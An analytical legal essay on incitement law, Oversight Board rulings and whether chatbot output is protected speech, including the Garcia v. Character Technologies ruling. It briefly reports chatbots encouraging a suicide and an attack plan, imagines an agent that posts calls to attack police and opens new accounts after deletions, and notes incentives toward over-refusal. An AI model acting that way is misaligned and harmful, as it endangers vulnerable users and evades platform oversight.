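Under international criminal law, a person who urges others to commit a crime is usually liable only if someone commits or attempts it. Direct and public incitement to genocide is an exception. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, does not set this requirement for that offence, according to a footnote reproduced in IRMCT's *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, part of a UN case law database. The offence is complete when the speaker addresses the public. *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) describes it as the only recognised substantive speech crime in international law and finds the limits on other hate speech ambiguous.

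The leading case on the word "direct" concerns Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba in Rwanda. On 19 April 1994, during the genocide of the Tutsi, he spoke to more than a hundred people who had gathered around the body of a young militiaman. He urged them to unite against the accomplices of the "Inkotanyi", a name for the mainly Tutsi rebel army. Taken literally, this was a call to fight people who helped an enemy force. The judges considered evidence about the Kinyarwanda language and found that the crowd understood the speech as a call to kill Tutsi in general, and that Akayesu knew they would.

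The UN tribunal for Rwanda therefore asked whether the intended audience "immediately grasped the implication" (quoted in IRMCT's *Direct incitement*), so a coded call is direct if the listeners know the code. On 2 September 1998 the tribunal convicted Akayesu of direct and public incitement, genocide and other crimes. This was the first judgment for genocide by an international court, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu*.

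The same tribunal later tried two founders of the radio station RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and Hassan Ngeze, editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. It convicted all three in 2003. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* argues that the trial judges blurred the difference between hate speech and incitement to genocide, and asks the appeal judges to clarify it. The appeal judges did so in 2007, finding that RTLM's broadcasts before the mass killing began on 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that the prosecution had not proved they directly called for genocide. Some later broadcasts did call for it directly. The judges reversed many of the convictions but upheld Nahimana's for incitement, because he had failed to stop his staff from making those later broadcasts.

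The appeal judges agreed that courts should consider the nuances of Kinyarwanda, and automated checks would be worst at judging those nuances. During the genocide, organisers used "work" to mean killing. A model asked in 1994 for a speech telling villagers to get to work would have had no basis for flagging the request without information about the place, the date and the local meaning. A classifier that looks for violent words would miss both the Rwandan terms and a code that people in one district invented last week. Today's models can probably recognise the Rwandan terms, which historians and courts have described at length, but they are likely to miss the new code.

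The crime also has to be public, so, like most of the European offences, it does not cover a private chat. A company can still adopt the idea that an offence can be complete before any violence occurs. The American judges in Charles Evers's case relied partly on the fact that no violence had followed his speeches, but a model has to respond before anyone can know whether violence will follow.

### Two Oversight Board decisions

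Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board operates independently and applies both Meta's rules and international human rights standards. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts.

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Donald Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home in peace and added, "We love you. You're very special." Less than two hours later, he called them "great patriots" in a written post. Facebook removed both posts and suspended him indefinitely the next day. His representatives told the Oversight Board that he had called for peace and that the Board should defer to American law. In *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), the Board replied that the First Amendment does not govern private companies, and it applied the Rabat factors.

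Nearly every factor counted against him. The riot was still going on, he was the president, and he had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram. The Board thought his "seemingly perfunctory" call for peace did not undo the effect of praising the attackers. It could not conclusively assess his intent, but found that he "likely knew or should have known" that the posts might legitimise or encourage violence.

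"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which the Rabat experts had expressly ruled out. The Board also applied a test for national, racial and religious hatred to a riot over an election. It had fair reason to relax the test, because losing a Facebook account is not a criminal conviction. But a reader could easily conclude from the decision that the posts met a test for criminal incitement, which the Board did not find. An American prosecution based on these two posts alone would have been very weak, because both told the crowd to leave.

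The Board upheld the suspension but not its indefinite length. Facebook had no published rule allowing indefinite suspensions and no criteria for ending one, so the Board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) deals with much less prominent people. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport on 29 July 2024, false rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots broke out across Britain. The Board considered three Facebook posts from that week:

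- A text called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants" and "terrorists" lived.
- A picture showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest in Newcastle and the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough".
- Another picture showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, pursuing a crying toddler past Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

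Meta's automated systems left all three posts up, and nobody at the company reviewed them until the Board took the cases. Meta then removed the text post but defended both pictures, which were probably AI-generated. It argued that the picture with the giant contained a call to gather but no threat or target. The Board found that this "strains credulity". Rioters had already attacked a hotel for asylum seekers and other buildings, and organisers had used the same hashtag for earlier riots, so a call to gather posted with that picture invited people to continue the violence. The Board rejected the picture of the toddler mainly because it portrayed Muslims in general as violent criminals.

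The user posted the picture six days before the protest in Newcastle. Clarence Brandenburg also announced his march on Congress six days ahead, and that was one reason his speech looked harmless. The Board nevertheless called the harm imminent, because the riots were already under way and any post might add to them. It seems to have judged imminence more by the state of the country than by the date of the protest.

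The speakers were ordinary users, and one post had fewer than 1,000 views. In Trump's case, his rank and audience had counted heavily against him. In this case, the Board covered speaker, intent and extent in one short paragraph, reasoning that even a post by someone without influence could go viral during severe disorder. It made no finding about what any of the three users intended. It is hard to see how these posts would have met the test if every factor were required. The Board weighed the factors together, and the context was bad enough to outweigh the rest.

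The Board said that automatic generation does not change whether an image breaks the rules. Digital Speech Lab's comment on the case, *Oversight Board Public Comment Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2024), likewise calls it irrelevant to the harm. This is right for Facebook, which has to judge the post whoever or whatever drew the image. The company that runs the image generator can refuse the request and stop the picture before anyone sees it, but only if its model has up-to-date information about events. In June 2024, before the riots, the picture of the giant would have been just an ugly cartoon. Meta did not designate Britain a high-risk location until 6 August, after all three posts had appeared. An AI company that took as long to update its model's instructions would also have been too late.

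### Kaye and douek on human rights law for companies

David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020, was a leading advocate for companies using these standards. In a 2019 report that the Oversight Board quotes, he acknowledged that companies "do not have the obligations of Governments" but argued that their impact requires them to consider the same kind of questions about users' freedom of expression. He argued that a company whose rules depart from international standards should explain why in advance. He also thought these standards would help companies resist government demands for censorship, because a company can refuse more easily by citing a treaty the government has signed than by citing its own terms of service.

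The legal scholar evelyn douek was more doubtful. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), she argued that the standards are too open-ended to settle most hard cases, so companies could adopt the language of human rights, gain legitimacy and change very little. States also developed this law for governments. A court can examine one restriction at length, while a platform makes millions of decisions, knows that many will be wrong, and has to choose which kind of mistake it prefers.

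The Board's decisions give some support to both arguments. Its flexible treatment of intent is roughly what one would expect from douek's argument, since the six factors did not stop it from using a lower standard than the experts had set. Facebook also told the Board that it had considered the same six factors before imposing an indefinite suspension. But the requirement of clear rules did constrain the company, because it led the Board to reject the indefinite penalty. The Board would have found it much harder to criticise a company that had promised only to be sensible.

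Kaye was writing mainly about platforms that remove what users have said, whereas a chatbot that declines to write a speech removes nothing. The chatbot's user still has a claim under Article 19, which protects the right to seek and receive information as well as to impart it, but that claim is weaker than the claim of a user whose speech is removed.

The general requirements of Article 19(3) are probably more useful to an AI company than the Rabat test, because they call for rules that users can find and for the mildest measure that works. For example, an AI model could leave out one line of a speech instead of refusing the whole speech.

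### The factors a model can observe

Content and form is the only Rabat factor that a model can examine completely, because it is writing the content. By searching the web, it can find part of the context, such as whether there are riots in Britain this week. Speaker, extent and intent are harder to assess, because the model usually can't check who will deliver the text, to how many people or for what purpose. Likelihood depends on the other five factors, so the model can't assess it with much more certainty than it can assess them.

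A company can sometimes tell who is speaking or how widely a post is likely to spread, and it could look for such cases. A request for two hundred versions of the same post, each in a different person's voice, is good evidence that someone plans to spread it widely. An AI agent that manages a social media account can check how many followers the account has before it posts. If a political party has built the model into its campaign software, the company that supplies the model knows roughly who is speaking.

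Without such evidence, a company that required all six factors before refusing would almost never refuse anything, because its model could rarely establish who was speaking or how many people the speech would reach. The company should instead assume an ordinary speaker and an uncertain audience, then weigh what the model can see. The British cases suggest that the missing information matters less than one might expect, since the Board gave very little weight to the three users' obscurity.

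### One speech in five versions

Here is a short invented speech:

> The officials who run this city have robbed us for years. They took the money for our roads and schools, and they laugh about it. They deserve to be beaten.

In the original version, an ordinary resident reads the passage to forty people at a public meeting in a calm city. No official is present, and nobody has attacked an official. Each of the other versions changes only one fact. Each version assumes that a court has imposed a modest fine for inciting violence, so that all three systems have something to judge. The verdicts below are predictions, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

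| Version | *Brandenburg* | Article 10 | Article 20(2) and Rabat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Protected | Probably protected | Does not apply, because officials are not a national, racial or religious group |
| The speaker names one official | Not incitement, though prosecutors might try a threat charge | Close, but the fine might stand | Does not apply |
| The speaker addresses an angry crowd outside the officials' building as they leave | Probably punishable if the speaker intended violence | Fine stands | Does not apply, though Article 19(3) would permit the fine |
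| The speaker adds that the men who beat a mayor last week were heroes | Protected | Fine probably stands, but a long prison sentence might not | Does not apply |
| The speaker accuses an ethnic minority instead of the officials | Protected | Fine stands | Applies, but the speech probably falls short of a crime |

Under *Brandenburg*, the original passage is an opinion about what the officials deserve, and nobody in the hall could act on it immediately. Only the presence of the crowd changes this. Gregory Hess won because he did not seem to be addressing anyone and spoke of "later", whereas this speaker is addressing angry people a few metres from the targets. A defence lawyer would still argue that "deserve" is not an instruction. Naming an official doesn't help prove incitement, because *Brandenburg* does not require specificity. Prosecutors might instead call the statement a threat, as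 they did with the posts in Oklahoma about shooting immigration agents, although the speaker never says that he will carry out the beating himself.

The European Court would be reluctant to accept a fine for the original passage, since it attacks public officials over public money and the city is calm. The Court would be more willing to accept one if the speaker named someone, because in Kamil Tekin Sürek's case it objected to a letter that exposed identifiable people to attack. Praise for last week's beating resembles Denis Leroy's cartoon about the attacks of 11 September, for which the Court accepted a small fine. The ethnic version would get the least protection, because the speaker justifies violence against part of the population and the penalty is mild.

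On a strict reading, the Rabat test does not apply to four of the five versions, however dangerous they are. The Oversight Board would probably apply it anyway, as it did in its case about the attack on the Capitol, and would then condemn the version spoken to the crowd.

The ethnic version falls within the subject of Article 20(2). Its content weighs against the speaker and he probably means it, but he has no particular influence, his audience is small and violence is unlikely in a calm city. If a statement must meet all six parts of the test, he has not committed a crime, though a state might justify a lesser penalty. If he gave the same speech to a mob outside the minority's place of worship, all three systems would let the state punish him.

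If a model received these five requests, the text would include the official's name, the praise for the beating and the ethnic target. It would not include the crowd unless the user mentioned it, and the crowd is the only change that makes the speech punishable as incitement in the United States. A model that applied *Brandenburg* to the text alone would therefore fulfill all five requests.

The European factors are much better for telling the versions apart with the evidence a model has. For a speech that someone intends to give, a company could let its model write the attack on the officials' corruption and suggest a different last line. The model could then refuse to call for the beating of a named person or an ethnic minority, or to praise men who had just beaten a mayor.

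## Whose intent counts when a machine writes the words

A campaigner tells a chatbot that she is leading a peaceful protest outside a detention centre that evening and asks for a rousing speech. The chatbot ends its draft with "Now let's tear down those gates", and she reads the speech aloud from her phone without checking it first. The angry crowd hears a call for immediate lawbreaking and tears down the gates. But the campaigner does not want anyone to break the law, the engineers who built the chatbot have never heard of the protest, and courts do not attribute intentions to software.

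Incitement requires a speaker who intends the lawbreaking, and a true threat requires one who at least disregards the risk of frightening someone. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that a model can produce dangerous text that no human wants, and often does so despite its developer's efforts to prevent it. A court that required a mental state would have to look for it in the user, the developer or the model's behavior.

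### The user who prompts

If the campaigner had asked for a speech that would get the gates torn down, a court could treat her like anyone who reads out a speechwriter's draft. Sunstein compares a user who posts a libel written by ChatGPT to a journalist who republishes a colleague's article. In both cases the court would examine what the person who spread the words knew. Salib likewise thinks an output becomes the user's own speech once she reviews and publishes it.

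This covers most deliberate misuse, but the campaigner would not be guilty, because *Brandenburg* protects careless speakers. She would probably still be protected if she had noticed the line, wondered whether the crowd might take it literally and read it out anyway. That would be reckless, which is enough for a threat but not for incitement.

Relying on the user's intent also fails when the user is the audience. Jaswant Singh Chail intended to attack the Queen, but his chatbot wrote the troubling words, and they encouraged him.

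*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests a libel rule that would help with AI agents. A public figure who sues for libel has to prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice whenever someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true. A similar rule for incitement would cover a user who tells an agent to post whatever will start a riot, even if he never reads the posts.

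### The developer who trains and deploys

A developer who trained a chatbot to urge attacks on mosques would plainly intend those attacks. The developer of a general-purpose model wants no violence but knows that the model will sometimes encourage it. In suits over deliberate injuries, as Ayres and Balkin note, the law treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as if he wanted it. A company whose model writes about violence often enough can be almost certain that some output will lead to an attack. The rule might then treat the company as if it intended the attack, but the same reasoning would mean that every car maker intends road deaths, even though knowing that some deaths will occur is very different from wanting them.

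General knowledge matters more in civil suits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a mother whose son died after months of conversations with chatbots accused Google of aiding and abetting the chatbots' maker. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Judge Anne Conway ruled that Google's alleged internal research into the dangers of a related model could support an inference that it knew the product was defective, even if nobody at Google knew about the boy.

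In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can know that its product endangers some users without knowing which ones. Neither kind of knowledge would be enough for a prosecutor alleging incitement, who would have to prove that someone at the company wanted the lawbreaking.

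A rule based on the developer's knowledge would miss any failure nobody foresaw, probably including the line about the gates. It would also reward a company for not testing its model, since the company would then know less.

### The model's observable behaviour

Courts cannot observe a human defendant's intent directly, so they usually infer it from what the person did. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a similar approach for AI. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies. They then set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They do not think this requires making the system a legal person.

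This approach could find an intention that no human had. An agent told to increase attendance at rallies might find that calls to attack the police draw the biggest crowds, and open a new account each time a platform deletes one. A human organiser who did this would look determined, as Billy Counterman did.

One stray line in a speech shows no such pattern. Chail's chatbot would also be a hard case, because it approved of his plan and later partly objected, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than the pursuit of a goal. The approach could also overstate intention, since a model playing a character who wants a riot may pursue the riot very persistently.

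Ayres and Balkin would simply presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption would probably cover the line about the gates. But likely violence is usually foreseeable, so for incitement the intent condition would add almost nothing to the likelihood condition. The law would protect a person whose careless words were very likely to start a riot, but not a machine that produced the same words. That difference may be acceptable as long as courts don't imprison anyone based on a program's presumed intent.

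### What the judge decided in Garcia

The exceptions for incitement and threats matter only if chatbot output is protected speech to begin with. If it is not, a legislature could ban violent output without satisfying either test. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first American case to examine whether generative AI output is protected speech.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He became strongly attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. In his last exchange with one of them, he asked what it would say if he could "come home" right away, and it urged him to. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, defective design and wrongful death, among other claims. Those three claims did not require her to prove that anyone intended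 his death. Proving intent would have been very hard, because the reply is dangerous only in light of what "home" seems to have meant to him.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. In her order of 21 May 2025, Conway first accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She thought the company was in a similar position to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had once let challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

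She then considered whether the users were receiving speech at all. The company compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway wanted to know how they were similar. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's interaction with a virtual world, but the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.)

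Judge Conway looked for guidance in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. If a platform's owners program an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett doubted whether the same is true if they use an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the classification to the tool, because perhaps no person has then chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool "at this stage of the litigation", so she was not prepared to hold that it was speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her not to dismiss the case before the parties could develop the facts.

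Conway did not decide whether the outputs are protected, though some of Garcia's supporters read her order as if she had. Tech Justice Law Project concluded that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. But Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia proposed belongs to a test for expressive conduct, such as burning a flag, though she thought that spoken and written words must be expressive too.

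Barrett's example doesn't fit the case very well because she was asking whether a platform's owners had expressed anything, while Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to read. People can have an interest in reading words that nobody chose. Sunstein gives the example of the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions when shaken. He thinks a law requiring it to answer favourably about the president would be unconstitutional.

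Conway also let the product liability claims proceed, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages and that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. If other courts follow Conway, families can sue over choices like these without proving what anyone intended and perhaps without a First Amendment dispute.

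A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE. FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled in January 2026.

In an August 2026 ruling on social media, a federal judge regarded personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests and not as speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the judge for protecting a platform's decision to block posts but not its decision to recommend them. The ruling may not carry over to chatbots, because a feed arranges what other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences. But the mirror comparison fits fairly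 well when a chatbot mostly repeats its user's opinions.

The question has also come up in the litigation over the Florida State shooting. In October 2026, a victim's widow told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whose speech it might be

Salib thinks the output of modern AI systems is nobody's protected speech. Developers do not speak through a model, because they build it to say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message to convey. Training a model to be kind does not make its output the developers' speech, just as parents who teach a child to be kind do not author what the child says.

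Salib argues that users aren't the speakers either, unless they adopt the output. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. Nobody would say Salib had made that mistake. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so they cannot protect words that none of those people spoke.

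Salib considers the reader's interest in receiving a model's words fairly weak. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. The Supreme Court recognised their interest but ruled against them because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping him out. If courts applied a similar standard to AI, a legislature with a genuine safety reason could ban AI-generated abstract calls for revolution, even though *Brandenburg* protects such calls when a person writes them.

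Sunstein reads the case narrowly, because governments have unusual power over who enters a country. Salib replies by citing *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California bar journalists from face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. But judges also give prison officials wide discretion, so *Pell* does not show that readers' rights are weak in ordinary life.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a harder case for Salib. The foreign senders had no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court still struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before it would deliver it. Salib attributes the decision to privacy, because the law forced dissidents to identify themselves. Privacy was certainly part of the problem, but the Court was still protecting readers.

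The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that if output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Salib would reject a safety reason that was only a pretext, but the law in *Kleindienst* openly singled out advocates of communism and survived.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, whose 2023 essay Salib criticises, suggest that in many common cases a model's output is the speech of the company that made it. They also rely on users' rights. The rootworm example is a good answer to their argument about companies, but it does not affect their argument about users, who may well want to read about rootworms.

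A company that claims the output as its own speech also takes a risk, because a court then has good reason to examine the company's intent or recklessness. If the company relies on readers' rights instead, it gets protection without taking on a speaker's responsibility.

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom argues that treating AI output as speech rather than conduct is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs an AI may give. FIRE takes a similar view. This is a strong argument against censorship, but it leaves open whose intent should count. Even fully protected speech is subject to the incitement exception, which requires a speaker who intends the lawbreaking. On a literal reading, a call to riot would have more protection if a chatbot wrote and posted it than if a person did.

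Sunstein's premise that speech unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from AI doesn't settle whose intent counts. The premise works for obscenity, which courts identify mainly from the material itself, but it works badly for incitement, because the speaker's intent helps determine whether the words are protected. Sunstein acknowledges that a company's liability might depend on its state of mind and calls this "uncharted waters".

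Readers' rights seem the best basis for protecting AI output. They explain why a ban on output that criticises the president would be wrong, even if the engineers who built the model had no views on the subject. But they do not supply the intent that is missing when a machine writes the words.

### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin would stop looking for intent when a program writes the words. In *Counterman*, Kagan required a guilty mind because fear of liability can keep people from speaking. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, they would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy the program, so that a company could not reduce its duties by replacing an employee with a machine.

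They develop this approach for libel and copyright and do not discuss incitement. Under their libel rules, a developer would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output, update it as new problems appeared and warn users. A warning would not excuse a bad design. If courts extended these rules to the campaigner's speech, they would not need to establish anyone's intent. They could ask how often the model adds calls for lawbreaking to protest speeches, whether the developer had tested for this, and whether a simple check would have removed the line.

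American courts often judge reasonable care with a formula that Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, and he used nearly the same formula three years later in *Dennis*. A reasonable-care standard would therefore bring back the weighing that *Brandenburg* replaced. A jury that has just heard about an attack may also overestimate how dangerous the words looked beforehand.

The threat of lawsuits can limit what a program writes by frightening its owner. Character Technologies' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. A refusal usually costs a company very little, while a lawsuit may cost it millions, so it has a strong incentive to make its model refuse thrillers and histories of terrorism along with calls to riot. Character Technologies also argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product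 liability claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes this argument and agrees that many cases support it.

Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights generally protect speech no more than speakers' rights do. Someone who knowingly libels a public figure is liable even if the public wants to read the libel. This does not quite answer the objection, because that speaker had a guilty state of mind. If a newspaper makes an honest mistake about a public figure, the law protects the false statement so that public debate can continue. Readers have much the same interest in a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes.

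Their copyright proposal would not hold a company liable for each infringing output if the company had taken reasonable steps, such as installing filters. A similar safe harbour for violent output would be a better answer because it would give companies less reason to refuse every doubtful request, provided they knew in advance which steps were enough.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas could also limit the chilling effect on speech. A duty to check users' ages, for example, does not stop adults from reading anything. The distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says, because agreeing is a design choice that also expresses an opinion.

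### Stated purpose and function

A company writing a content policy does not have to find anyone guilty, so it does not need proof of intent. It can consider the user's stated purpose and what the text would help or encourage people to do.

A user's stated purpose is stronger evidence when it is violent than when it is innocent. Few people falsely claim that they want to hurt someone, but anyone planning violence can invent an innocent reason for a request. A model should therefore take a violent purpose seriously even if the requested text looks harmless. For example, a friendly message inviting a man to a car park becomes objectionable if the user mentions that the user's friends will be waiting there to beat the man up.

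A user's innocent purpose deserves less weight. In April 2023 Sunstein asked ChatGPT to write, "for fun", a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and it wrote one that included satisfied customers. The next day he asked for a false advertisement about chocolate brownies without saying it was for fun, and it refused. The advertised product had also changed, so the words "for fun" may not have made the difference. They shouldn't make a difference, because the aspirin advertisement would be just as misleading to a patient whatever Sunstein's reason for requesting it.

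Judging a text by its function avoids this problem. A speech that tells a crowd to burn down a particular building tonight could serve as a call to arson no matter who asked for it, and a model can recognise that from the words. But a policy based only on function would allow the invitation to the car park. It would also block requests from a company that needs realistic calls to violence to train its content moderators. An innocent purpose should count for more when there is evidence for it, such as when the AI company has checked who the customer is.

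A model can also use the user's purpose to check its own additions. The campaigner said her protest was peaceful, and a line about tearing down gates did not serve that purpose. A model that compared its draft with her request would have had good reason to delete the line before she read it to the crowd.

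## Fiction, history and satire versus advocacy

"Now let's tear down those gates" could also be a line in a novel about a protest, where readers wouldn't take it as an instruction. Courts in America and Europe have often had to decide how much it matters that violent words appear in a story, song, game or poem. They usually protect depictions of violence, but they do not treat fiction as a complete defence. People routinely ask chatbots for violent fiction, but fiction is also an obvious excuse for someone who wants harmful content.

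### Violent games and fairy tales

In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting certain violent video games to minors. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being" in a patently offensive way. Seven U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them. California had modelled its law on obscenity statutes, but obscenity covers only sexual material, and Scalia found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He pointed to Grimm's fairy tales, in which Snow White's stepmother dances to death in red-hot slippers and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

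A story with a political message is still protected speech. "Everyone is familiar with instances of propaganda through fiction," Scalia wrote, quoting *Winters v. New York* (1948). In that case, the Court struck down as too vague a law against collecting stories of "bloodshed and lust" in a way that might incite crime.

The evidence that violent games caused violence was weak. In one experiment, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's main expert had admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects as violent games. Justices Alito and Roberts agreed only with the result. They thought California's law was too vague but would have let legislators write a clearer one.

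### A song and a game blamed for suicides

*Brown* left the incitement exception in place, so a song or story could still fall within it. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc*, Croskey (1988) explained for a California appeals court why one song fell outside it. John McCollum, aged nineteen, had killed himself in 1984 after an evening listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and his record company, relying mainly on "Suicide Solution", which has barely audible lines during an instrumental break urging the listener to get a gun and shoot.

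Croskey found no command to do anything concrete at a specific time. McCollum had not been listening to that song when he died, and its lyrics could just as easily mean the opposite of what his parents thought. Osbourne was also free to express the view that suicide is acceptable, which Croskey noted has a long intellectual tradition. These are good reasons, though he dismissed the half-hidden lines rather quickly as unintelligible.

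He went further and wrote that lyrics and poetry "simply are not intended to be and should not be read literally". The company's lawyers had made a similar point by comparing the song to Hamlet's soliloquy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). But Hamlet is talking to himself, whereas McCollum's parents complained that Osbourne often addressed the listener as "you".

Other families tried to avoid the incitement test. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (California Court of Appeal, 1981), lawyers for a nine-year-old girl set out to prove that NBC had been negligent and reckless in broadcasting a film that her attackers had allegedly copied. The girl lost because her lawyers did not claim that the film incited anyone.

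Sheila Watters blamed the suicide of her son, Johnny Burnett, on Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players take the roles of characters in an imaginary ancient world. The trial judge's 1989 *Memorandum Opinion* held that the First Amendment protected the material "whether it is classified as literature or merely a game". Writing for a federal appeals court in *Watters v. TSR, Inc*, Nelson (1990) upheld the result but relied on Kentucky's negligence law. He wrote that the booklets described a "let's pretend" game and that its maker could not have foreseen Johnny's death, since his own mother had not.

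In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for FIRE, Tone (2026) uses both cases to argue against families who sue AI companies. He says the appeals court in *Watters* rejected the claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas, which is closer to the trial judge's reasoning than to Nelson's. The difference matters for chatbots because First Amendment protection for a game's storylines may apply whatever the maker knew about a player, while a finding that nobody could have foreseen a death depends on what the maker knew.

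### Two police officers in a rap song

In April 2012 Pittsburgh police arrested Jamal Knox and Rashee Beasley after Knox sped away from a traffic stop and crashed. While the charges were pending, they recorded a rap song about killing police officers. Knox dedicated his first verse to Officer Kosko and Detective Zeltner, who were due to testify against him. He rapped that he knew when a shift ended and would attack "where you sleep". Someone else uploaded the song to YouTube, and a link appeared on a public Facebook page that probably belonged to Beasley. A judge sitting without a jury convicted Knox of making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses.

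Saylor (2018), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox*, upheld those convictions for the state's highest court. He accepted that rappers often adopt a persona, and that Knox's stage name, "Mayhem Mal", and the song's elaborate production suggested he had done so. But he thought the names of real witnesses, the details about their shifts and the complaint about money the police had seized showed that Knox was serious. The officers took him seriously; Kosko gave the song as one reason for leaving the force, and Zeltner received time off and a security detail.

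Saylor also relied on lines in which Knox said that he would make the city believe him and that his mother had told him not to put the song on CD. These lines are much weaker evidence, because narrators have long insisted that their stories are true. The Defender Association of Philadelphia told the court that first-person fantasies of murderous revenge are a recurring genre in rap, and it doubted the trial judge's interpretation of the slang. A law review article, *Searching for Truth in the First Amendment's True Threat Doctrine*, uses the case to show the doctrine's hazards.

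The ruling came before *Counterman*, but the trial judge had found that Knox intended to intimidate the officers, which is more than the recklessness *Counterman* requires. Saylor refused to give any genre blanket protection, since anyone could then threaten people safely by setting the threat to music. This is hard to reconcile with Croskey's statement that nobody should read lyrics literally. The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile, because McCollum's parents had to show that the lyrics commanded listeners to act, and a threat can frighten its target without commanding anything.

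### Poems and a novel in Strasbourg

In 1991 Hüseyin Karataş, a psychologist in Istanbul, published a book of poems about rebellions in Dersim, a Kurdish region where clans fought government forces between 1847 and 1938. The poems' speakers promise to wash blood in blood and invite the reader "to freedom, to death". A Turkish court sentenced him to twenty months in prison and a fine for separatist propaganda. It later cut the prison term to just over thirteen months and more than doubled the fine. In one passage, a dying man of seventy-five predicts that young Kurds will take revenge. Karataş had told the court that this passage was a quotation and did not reflect his own opinions.

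In *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), twelve of seventeen judges at the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. They conceded that the poems, taken literally, might incite readers to violence. But Karataş was a private individual writing in a form that few people read, and they considered the poems "less a call to an uprising than an expression of deep distress". They also gave great weight to the severity of his sentence. They did not rely on his argument that he was quoting a character, so the medium and the audience helped him more than that argument did.

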